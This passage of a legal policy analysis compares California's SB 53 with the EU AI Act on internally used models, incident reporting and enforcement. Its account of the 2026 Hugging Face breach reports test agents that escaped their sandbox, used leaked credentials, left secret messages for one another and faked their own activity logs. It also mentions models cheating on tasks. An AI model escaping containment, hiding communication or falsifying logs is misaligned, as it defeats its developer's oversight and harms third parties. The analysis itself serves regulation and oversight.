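On one reading, the duties start only when a provider places a model on the market. Article 2 applies the Act to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose AI models. For AI systems, meaning models together with the software that puts them to use, it also covers "putting into service". According to the European Union's *Article 2 Scope*, this includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the Union. Lawmakers did not extend "putting into service" to models. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the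 market, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before that point.

Recital 97 supports this reading by stating that the obligations should apply "once" a model is on the market. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. They can help a court interpret the law's articles but cannot override them.

The other reading is that Article 55 applies throughout a model's life. The European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) covers risks from developing and using a model, as well as from placing it on the market. A duty to mitigate development risks would achieve little if it began after most of the development was over. Recital 114, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for model evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market".

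The European Commission takes this second view in its guidelines. It considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run, and that providers must assess and mitigate systemic risk continuously from then on, with more thorough work before key decisions. Giving the whole company access to the model would presumably be one such decision.

Supporters of the first reading can answer some of this. A could satisfy Recital 114 by finishing its evaluations the day before release, even if it had no duty to carry out an assessment in June. They can also treat the early notification of a model in training as a special duty because, according to Recital 112, it helps the AI Office "anticipate the placing on the market".

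For a model that the company plans to release in the EU, the text supports the second reading better. Article 55 lists development separately from placing on the market and use, and Article 52 already calls the company a "provider" when it must notify the Commission of a model that is still in training. Article 2(8) is the best counterargument, but it is more convincing for the training run than for use of the finished model. When A's engineers use that model to write the company's software, they are doing more than researching or testing it.

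The question remains open, though. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, and Christoph Winter, the commentary's general editor, says in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential provisions in this part of the Act "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

The dispute matters less for A because A has signed the Code of Practice, whose acceptance criteria apply to using a model as well as releasing it. Signatories also commit to assessing systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle and to retesting the model at certain points, such as when they give it new tools or more computing power. But because A defines its own risk tiers, it could treat its offices as a low-risk setting and apply weaker safeguards there. A company that has not signed, such as Meta, has more to gain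 from arguing that Article 55 does not yet apply.

### A model that is never released

Suppose company A decides in September not to sell the model. It keeps the model to help its researchers and sells a smaller one trained on the large model's outputs. The argument for covering the large model before release is then much weaker, because the EU AI Act defines a provider partly as someone who places a model on the market.

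The Code does not solve this problem because, as Kwon and Casper explain, it covers only models that already fall within the Act. A company that planned from the start to keep a model internal could argue that it was not the model's provider and did not have to notify the AI Office, which might then never learn that the model existed.

Using a model internally can count as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others. The European Commission also counts internal use that affects the rights of people in the Union. If A used the model to decide which European customers to ban, that would probably meet this test, but having engineers use it to tidy their code probably would not. Using it to train the next commercial model is a less clear case, and the answer may depend on whether A could have built the new model without it.

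Pistillo prefers a different argument, based on Recital 97. Under that recital, a model counts as being on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts the system into service. An internal model is of little use without tools, permissions and an interface, so most internal models will be part of a system. The recital has an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. But the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

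The argument is strong when A has staff in the EU. If engineers in a Dublin office use A's internal coding system, A has put it into service for its own use in the Union. The argument is much weaker if A lets only its Californian staff use the system. Pistillo suggests that the Act could still apply if A sent the results to colleagues in Europe, since Article 2(1)(c) covers systems whose output people use in the Union. But that provision mentions only AI systems, so it is unclear whether it would bring the model under Article 55.

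An even broader interpretation would treat any use in a provider's own business as placing on the market, because the Act's definition refers to supply for use "in the course of a commercial activity". Pistillo acknowledges that this would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. This interpretation also gives "market" a meaning far from its ordinary one.

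Company A might instead claim the Act's research exception. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company has built and used only for "scientific research and development". Company A trained this model to sell it, so the company cannot easily meet that test. A company that built a model only to carry out AI research would have a better case, and the outcome would depend on what "scientific" means.

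Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with product-oriented research. To find the boundary, Pistillo looks to the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. The nearest equivalent in AI would be small laboratory experiments, such as training a model to misbehave in order to study that behavior. Research on making training runs use chips more efficiently would be product-oriented.

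However, size is a doubtful test of whether research is scientific. Research at the Large Hadron Collider is scientific despite its enormous scale, and under EU data protection law, scientific research is a broad category that includes technological development and privately funded work. *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of an earlier version of Pistillo's analysis published by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts that the Commission might choose a definition that includes very large-scale research.

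Whether Article 55 applies to a model that A never releases therefore seems to depend on where and how A uses it. It probably applies if A's European staff use the model within an AI system or if A relies on it to provide a service to Europeans, but probably not if A keeps the model among engineers in California and uses it only for research. California's law is much clearer. A's framework must cover the model, and A must send Cal OES summaries of any assessments for as long as it uses the model, even if it never releases it.

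The two European arguments also lead to different reporting duties. If internal use counts as placing on the market, A must send the AI Office a Model Report when that use begins. If Article 55 applies only because it covers the model's whole lifecycle, A must assess and mitigate the risks, but the Code does not yet require it to send a Model Report.

### What the authorities know from June to September

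The table follows the original plan, in which A releases the model on 15 September. We assume that only A's Californian staff use the model before then, and that A sends its summaries to Cal OES on the last day of February, May, August and November. We also assume that the model causes no incident and that A provides only what the law requires.

| Month in 2027 | What A does | What Cal OES knows | What the AI Office knows |
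|---|---|---|---|
| June | Starts a trial with 40 engineers on 7 June and finishes a risk assessment on 25 June | Nothing about this model | A is training, or has trained, a model with about 3.0 × 10^26 operations, according to its notification in March |
| July | Gives the model to all staff, lets it start training runs and tests it again under the Code | Nothing more | Nothing more |
| August | Sends its summary on 31 August | A's summary of the June and July assessments | Nothing more |
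| September | Releases the model on 15 September | The public transparency report | The Model Report, or an interim version |

The AI Office learns of the model 12 weeks before the trial starts, but A does not have to tell the office when the trial begins or what the tests find. Cal OES gets no early notice of the model, but it receives an account of the risks 15 days before the AI Office does. Neither authority necessarily sees detailed test results before release.

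In this example, California first learns of the model 85 days after the trial begins. The longest possible delay is roughly the time A takes to finish an assessment plus one full reporting interval. If A finishes on the first day of the trial, just after sending a summary, Cal OES waits about three months. If A finishes on 1 September instead, the next summary is due on 30 November, 176 days after the trial began.

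A company could start using a model internally just after sending Cal OES one summary and release it before the next. Cal OES would then receive the confidential account of the model's internal risks only after customers had the model and the transparency report had revealed its existence. This could happen often, since METR's average for the time between internal use and release is two months, which is shorter than the three months between summaries.

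A model that stays inside the company has no release date to act as a deadline, and SB 53 sets no deadline for the first assessment. It also sets no maximum interval between summaries. If A neither assessed the model nor released it, California might never learn of it unless an employee reported it or the model caused an incident that A had to disclose.

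## Reporting safety incidents

Both laws require developers to tell the authorities when something goes badly wrong with a model. These reports have no regular schedule, so when a developer must report depends on which events count. Such duties are new, and as of July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted them for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed two months later with SB 53.

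A year later, OpenAI models being tested internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data sets. California's emergency office concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the breach, which shows how much the two laws' definitions matter.

### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53 requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report "critical safety incidents" involving its frontier models to Cal OES. AGORA's copy of the statute lists four kinds:

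- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it

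Deception is the only kind of incident that can be reportable before anyone suffers harm. The thresholds for the other kinds produce odd results. A developer that lost control of a model would have to report it if one person broke an arm as a result, but might not have to if the model destroyed $900 million of property without injuring anyone, because the damage would fall short of the $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk.

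Under SB 53, a company also does not have to report the theft of a model's weights until it leads to an injury or a death. In the earlier example, one of Tamarack's engineers copied the weights of its model T-4. Even if he sold them to a criminal group, Tamarack would not yet have to tell Cal OES.

### Deadlines, contents and readers in California

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours.

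SB 53's 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If the criminal group threatened to use T-4 in an attack the next day, the danger would be imminent. But the theft would not yet have injured anyone, so it would not be a critical safety incident and the 24-hour deadline would not apply, though Tamarack would presumably call the police anyway.

The report itself is short. The statute has Cal OES set up a form that asks for four things:

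- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain description
- whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model

A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

Members of the public can also report incidents through Cal OES's confidential portal. The office must review developers' reports and may review the public's. Before sending an incident report to the legislature or to other state or federal authorities, Cal OES and the Attorney General must strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act.

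Cal OES may also accept a federal reporting rule as a substitute if the rule is substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rule satisfies this part of SB 53 by following that rule, and violates SB 53 if it doesn't follow it.

### The European definition and deadlines

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Where appropriate, they must also inform national authorities, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. Article 3(49) of the Act, which DLA Piper (2025) summarises, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

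- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader than California's in most respects. It covers serious property damage well below $1 billion and harm that a model causes only indirectly. But it does not cover a model that deceives its developer without further consequences.

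The definition is also vague about how bad the harm must be. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents, published in September 2025 (European Commission, 2025), covers high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes general-purpose models. The Code of Practice does not settle the criteria either, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, so providers have some leeway.

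The Code sets reporting deadlines for signatories. They run from the day the provider becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident, and they also apply if the provider reasonably suspects that its model caused the incident.

| What the model was involved in | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
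| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The Code's list includes cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's four outcomes do not. Because the Code sets a separate deadline for serious breaches, the more natural reading is that signatories have promised to report them even if they lead to none of those outcomes. On that reading, Tamarack would have five days to report the theft of T-4's weights to the AI Office. A signatory could still argue that it has to report a breach only if the breach also led to one of the four outcomes.

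The first report must identify the model and give the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, and the available evidence of the model's role. The provider must also explain what it has done or plans to do in response, and what it recommends the authorities do.

The Code's safety chapter also requires signatories to investigate the causes and effects of an incident. They must analyse which of the model's outputs led to it, which inputs produced those outputs, and whether any safeguards failed or were bypassed. They must also look for related patterns, such as earlier near misses. Signatories must update their report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days after that.

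The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The Commission also said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, with their usual safeguards reduced. It ran them as agents, which carry out long series of actions on their own. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment without internet access, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

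OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's released models. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI (2026) had said earlier that it never intended to release the research model.

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. The tests resumed after repairs, and from 10 July the agents used Hugging Face credentials they had found online. They then gained access to dozens of the company's servers.

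Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. It had already notified law enforcement, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. OpenAI connected the breach to its test the next day and said so publicly on 21 July.

About 1,200 agents found where the others were leaving messages, and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach reports about 17,600 recovered actions from the campaign over roughly four and a half days.

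The known harm was small by comparison. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal data sets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models on its platform. The agents also copied some private test data into a public data set. There are no reports of injuries.

### Whether SB 53 required a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's Homeland Security Division, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53.

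Three of the four categories support him. The category for weights requires death or bodily injury, so it would not apply even if the agents had reached a model's weights. No catastrophic risk materialised, because the damage was far below 50 serious injuries or $1 billion. The category for loss of control does not apply either, because nobody was injured, even though OpenAI lost control of its models in any ordinary sense when they spent days doing things it had tried to prevent.

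Two accounts from July 2026 disagree on whether the breach falls under the remaining category, deception. KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". Arnold and Llerena think one could argue that the breach meets each part of the category taken separately, but find it far less clear that it meets all of them together.

The text of SB 53 supports Arnold and Llerena. It excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", where the behaviour is deceiving the developer to get around its controls. OpenAI designed its test to measure how well models could attack the software it gave them, not whether they would deceive OpenAI.

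KQED also describes a test that comes closer to the exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception. In April, a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's model Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. If the model had used deception to do so, Anthropic could have said that the test was designed to elicit it. But the exclusion applies only to the deception category. If a model under test injured someone after its developer lost control of it, the developer would have to report the incident regardless of the test's design.

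OpenAI could reply that a model in a hacking test is invited to get around obstacles, including OpenAI's own controls. But on that reading, a developer would not have to report deception that occurs during almost any test of a dangerous ability, even if the developer never meant to test for deception.

The breach must also involve "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer". When Arnold and Llerena wrote, public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions or had simply used every available means to solve the task. On 26 August, 16 days after Snow gave his view, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their investigation, which provided better evidence. According to Mission Local, they found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. If OpenAI relied on those logs to monitor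 the agents, this looks like deception of the developer.

The hardest part to satisfy is "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities make its actions potentially more consequential, and that this breach fell far short of mass injury or billion-dollar damage. OpenAI could also argue that the breach revealed an existing risk rather than increasing it. SB 53 doesn't say what baseline to measure an increase against.

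On the other hand, the behaviour can demonstrate a greater risk, as the statute requires, without anyone having suffered catastrophic harm. The breach also involved an unsupervised cyberattack and models evading their developer's control, both of which the statute lists under catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that its models were reaching a level that could allow for "real loss of control". These public statements would make it awkward for OpenAI to maintain that the incident demonstrated no material increase in risk.

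So it is unclear whether the law required OpenAI to make a report. Evidence published in August, after Snow spoke, strengthens the case for reporting. The question also matters in New York and Illinois, which use the same definition. California Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the breach, according to Mission Local.

### What a Californian report would have told the state

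If the breach was reportable and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the report was due by 4 August. The report would probably have needed only the date, a sentence on why the event qualified, a note that it involved internal use, and a short description. This is far less than OpenAI included in its public statement of 21 July. The description could have read: "Between 10 and 19 July, models under internal test left their test environment and gained access to another company's systems. We have stopped the tests and are investigating."

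Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a report would leave open, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether earlier incidents should have warned it. OpenAI's account in August answered some of them. The company had missed the signs in May and had not applied its system for monitoring models' written reasoning to these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

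These were failures in how the company managed its tests and passed on warnings. An incident report, however, is about an event involving a model, and California's form has no question about what the company did wrong. The Code comes closer to covering such failures because its analysis of causes must include failed safeguards.

Voluntary disclosure also has limits. METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company responded.

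### Whether the European rules required a report

The European case is simpler because OpenAI has signed the whole Code. A cyberattack on another company's servers fits the Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI learned of its models' role on 20 July, so its first report was due by 25 July, ten days before California's deadline would have expired.

The case under the Act alone is weaker. Nobody died, Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure, and the company contained the intrusion, so any disruption does not seem irreversible. The theft of data and credentials might count as serious harm to property. If the agents read people's personal data, the breach might also have infringed data protection rules, which protect a fundamental right. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's breach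 was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

One reason for doubt is the dispute over whether Article 55 covers unreleased models. If it applies only once a model is on the market, OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report on its research model. This defence would be much stronger if GPT-5.6 Sol had not also taken part in the breach, since the Code covers a model's indirect involvement too.

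The Act excludes research and testing but not testing in real-world conditions, so the exclusion might not help OpenAI. Its agents acted on a real company's servers, although OpenAI had not planned a real-world test. MLex (2026) quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, who argues that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. Recital 115 also supports reporting, because it refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model.

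The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, including testing like OpenAI's, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". A company that has five days to report an incident can't wait for the Commission to assess it first.

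### What the AI Office learned

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into three companies during tests. On 31 July, Commission officials said that both developers had informed them of the incidents before going public, according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI must therefore have told the Commission by 21 July, a day after it made the connection.

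This was well within the Code's five-day deadline if the briefing counts as a report. But the officials did not call it a report, and a briefing need not include everything the Code requires. One official said the Commission would see whether it had to follow up "more formally".

OpenAI has been inconsistent about filing formal reports. In September the Commission confirmed that it had received a report about a dormant German-language wiki, which OpenAI's agents had taken over in the spring and used to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the agents wrote about 18,000 posts on the wiki but stole nothing and caused no measurable harm. The Commission would not say when the report arrived. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security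 incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company.

By October the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over the breaches, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported. The AI Office sent the companies formal requests for information after finding that the documents they had provided voluntarily were insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. There is no known public decision on whether the Hugging Face breach was a serious incident under the Act.

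### The harm threshold or the focus on released models

Changing the facts shows which part of each law causes the trouble. The table assumes that the company has signed the Code.

| Event | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| The breach as it happened | Arguable, but Cal OES says no | Probably reportable within 5 days |
| The same breach, but only the unreleased model takes part | Same as above | Disputed |
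| The same breach, but loss of control leads to an injury | Reportable within 15 days | Probably reportable within 5 days |
| A thief copies a released model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Not reportable | Reportable within 5 days |
| A released model deceives its developer's monitoring in normal use, with no other consequences | Reportable if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably not reportable |

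In California, the breach did not meet the harm threshold. SB 53's duty to report incidents does not depend on whether a model has been released, and the reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. If the legislature removed the words about death and bodily injury from the loss-of-control category, the breach would almost certainly be reportable, whether or not OpenAI had released the models.

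In the EU, the bigger problem is that the rules focus on released models. The Code already covers a serious cyberattack that injures nobody, but a company can argue that neither the Act nor the Code applies to a model it keeps for itself. The Act also has a harm threshold, so a company that has not signed the Code could argue both that the Act doesn't cover its unreleased model and that the incident falls below the threshold.

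Arnold and Llerena want lawmakers to lower the threshold for harm and pay more attention to unreleased models. Lowering the threshold would be enough for incident reports in California. Attention to unreleased models matters more for what the state knows before an incident, for example from the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use.

California's deception category has some merit because it could reveal a model's dangerous tendency before anyone is hurt. The European definition has no equivalent, although a near miss can oblige a signatory to update its Model Report. But California's category has so many conditions that a company may have to finish a long investigation before it knows whether it must report.

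### Reasons for a narrow duty

A Cal OES spokesperson defended the law's narrow scope, telling Mission Local that it was not meant to have AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. Models often misbehave during testing. Arnold and Llerena themselves cite a METR report which found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If developers had to report every attempt, officials could miss a serious breach among thousands of trivial reports.

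Arnold and Llerena would choose which incidents companies report by how much the government could learn from them about risk. They suggest covering events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in areas such as biology and cyberattacks, or reveal failures of safety or security. Companies could combine less urgent events in periodic reports, which would reduce the number of filings. But "unexpected" is no easier to define than "deceptive", so they also want regulators to be able to refine the rules. SB 53's section on incidents lets Cal OES make regulations only about federal substitutes.

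Cost is another objection. In 2025 OpenAI warned Governor Newsom that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, made a similar point in August 2026 after OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. He said that more staff, technology and internal committees would burden smaller developers and could protect established companies from competition (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

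Those costs come mainly from monitoring models and securing them. Filling in California's form takes very little work, but a narrow definition of a reportable incident can add work, because the developer must first determine whether its model was deceptive, what its test was designed to elicit and whether catastrophic risk has increased. A simpler rule that covered any unauthorised access to another company's systems would include more events but require less legal analysis.

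A detailed early report could distract engineers still trying to contain a breach. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring a simple notice first and the details later, which is roughly how the Code works.

Confidentiality is a stronger concern. The agents in the Hugging Face breach exploited flaws that the software's makers did not know about. If a detailed report had leaked before the makers fixed those flaws, criminals could have used it. That risk is a good reason to protect the reports and perhaps to leave technical details out of the first one. But SB 53 already keeps incident reports out of public records, so the risk of a leak doesn't justify hiding the event from Cal OES.

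A broad duty could also discourage companies from looking for problems, because the company with the best monitoring would file the most reports and might look the most dangerous. When KQED reported on the breach in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment, but it may have happened at other companies too. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies submit anonymised, combined reports so that they do not suffer for finding problems.

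A narrow duty leaves this incentive in place, because the deadlines in both California and the EU start only when the company learns of the incident. OpenAI's monitoring missed the takeover of the German wiki, and outside researchers found it. The Code asks signatories to consider searching media reports, social media and research papers for incidents, and making it easier for users and others to report them. SB 53 doesn't require any particular method of finding incidents, but large developers must describe theirs in their frameworks.

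## Checking compliance and enforcing the duties

The frameworks, reports and incident notices described so far all come from the company itself. To enforce the two laws, someone else must be able to check whether the company handled a model as it promised, and to penalise or stop the company if it did not.

### What an outsider can check

Suppose a journalist wants to know whether Tamarack followed its framework when it released T-4. In the framework, the company promises four weeks of outside testing before every release, and a filter on dangerous biology questions for any model that crosses the biology threshold.

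She needs the version of the framework that applied on release day. Tamarack has to publish its current framework, but SB 53 doesn't clearly require it to keep old versions online, so she may have to search a web archive. She then reads T-4's transparency report to see which promises the test results triggered. If T-4 crossed the biology threshold, Tamarack was obliged to add a filter, and she can check for it by asking T-4 questions. The report must also describe how much outside evaluators were involved, and the testing laboratory might tell her how long it had to test the model.

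Other promises leave no public record, so she cannot see whether a committee met before the release, how carefully Tamarack vetted its engineers, or what safeguards it applied during internal use. She would also struggle to challenge a finding that T-4 stayed below the threshold, because Tamarack only has to summarise its results. This is a serious limit, since such a finding releases the company from every promise that applies only above the threshold.

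California officials can also see the confidential summaries and incident reports that companies send to Cal OES. But SB 53 gives no official the power to inspect a company or test its models. The Attorney General has to rely on his power to subpoena documents, which he can use whatever law is at issue. Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

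### Violations and penalties under SB 53

A large frontier developer can face a civil penalty under SB 53 if it does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send a document that the law requires
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to comply with its own framework

The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The statute has no rule for counting violations. If Tamarack skipped a promised test on three models, it probably committed three violations. If it left a security promise unfulfilled for 200 days, a court might count one violation or 200.

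Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty under SB 53. If he lacks the evidence, staff or will to bring a case, no customer, competitor or victim can sue for it instead.

SB 53 prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead people about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. These rules cover interviews and blog posts as well as the documents that the law requires.

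A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose Tamarack announces that its filter blocks 99 per cent of dangerous questions, and the test behind that figure later proves faulty. Tamarack has a good defence if it had sound reasons to trust the test, but not if its own engineers had warned that the test was broken.

The good-faith exception applies only to statements. A company that fails to follow its framework violates SB 53 even if it believed it was complying, although an honest mistake would presumably reduce the penalty.

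SB 53 prohibits smaller developers, such as Company B with its $300 million in revenue, from lying about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause doesn't cover them. The Attorney General would have to use another law to punish Company B for lying.

### Protection for employees who speak up

Employees may be the only people outside management who know that a company has broken a promise. SB 53 added protections for some of them to California's Labor Code. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop covered employees from disclosing a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, and may not retaliate against them if they do. The employees need reasonable cause to believe their information shows such a violation or danger, but they do not have to be right.

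The protection covers disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem, but not to journalists. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once she shows that her disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way anyway.

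Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the person who made the report every month and brief their officers and directors every quarter.

The main limit of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

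Suppose a Tamarack engineer who maintains servers notices that agents under test are reaching the internet. Risk assessment isn't her job, so SB 53 probably does not protect her. California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she told a government agency about what she reasonably believed was a violation of law. But if Tamarack promised nothing in its framework about containing agents, she may have no violation to report. Weak commitments in a framework can therefore also weaken protection for employees who notice a danger.

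The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants. The AI Office also runs a confidential channel for reports. But the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it may give little protection to an engineer in San Francisco. The Code of Practice partly fills this gap. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include not retaliating against workers who report systemic risks.

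### The AI Office's powers

Through the AI Office, the European Commission has much stronger powers to investigate than California gives anyone under SB 53.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It can fine a provider that refuses or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, without first proving that a model was dangerous. In California, if a company resists a subpoena, the Attorney General has to ask a court to enforce it.

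Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when the documents are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider must give access to the model, which can include access to the source code. If Company A reported that its model had fallen just short of a biology threshold, the AI Office could repeat the test.

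Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can also require the provider to reduce a risk, but only if its evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. The Commission can also accept commitments from the provider and make them binding.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent violations. The maximum for A, with $4 billion in revenue, is about $120 million. Three per cent of B's revenue is $9 million, so B's maximum is €15 million. Before fining a provider, the Commission has to send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

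A company that breaks its own framework does not automatically violate the AI Act, because the framework comes from a voluntary code. The Commission would also have to show that the company failed to meet Article 55, and the broken promise would be useful evidence of that. California's rule is simpler because the Attorney General only has to prove what the company promised and what it did.

Outsiders have few formal ways to start a case under the EU AI Act. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can lodge a complaint about its provider, but the Act gives ordinary users and researchers no such right.

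The Commission has had its full powers only since August 2026. As of early December, its only known use of them was to send formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic that autumn. It is not known to have evaluated a model, restricted one or fined a company. Four months is too short to judge its enforcement, because the EU is slow to enforce its laws against technology companies. The Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, two years after opening proceedings against X in December 2023.

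### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53's duty to comply with a framework had its first public test five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes these as protections against misalignment, which occurs when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. They are supposed to prevent a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities.

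The Midas Project reads the framework as requiring these safeguards once a model reaches the high category for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that a model needs them only if it reaches that category "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability and so did not need the safeguards.

OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed, writing that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

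Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, the company must also be right about the model's autonomy. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This gives an investigator good reason to ask for the test results, though it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the kind of autonomy the framework describes.

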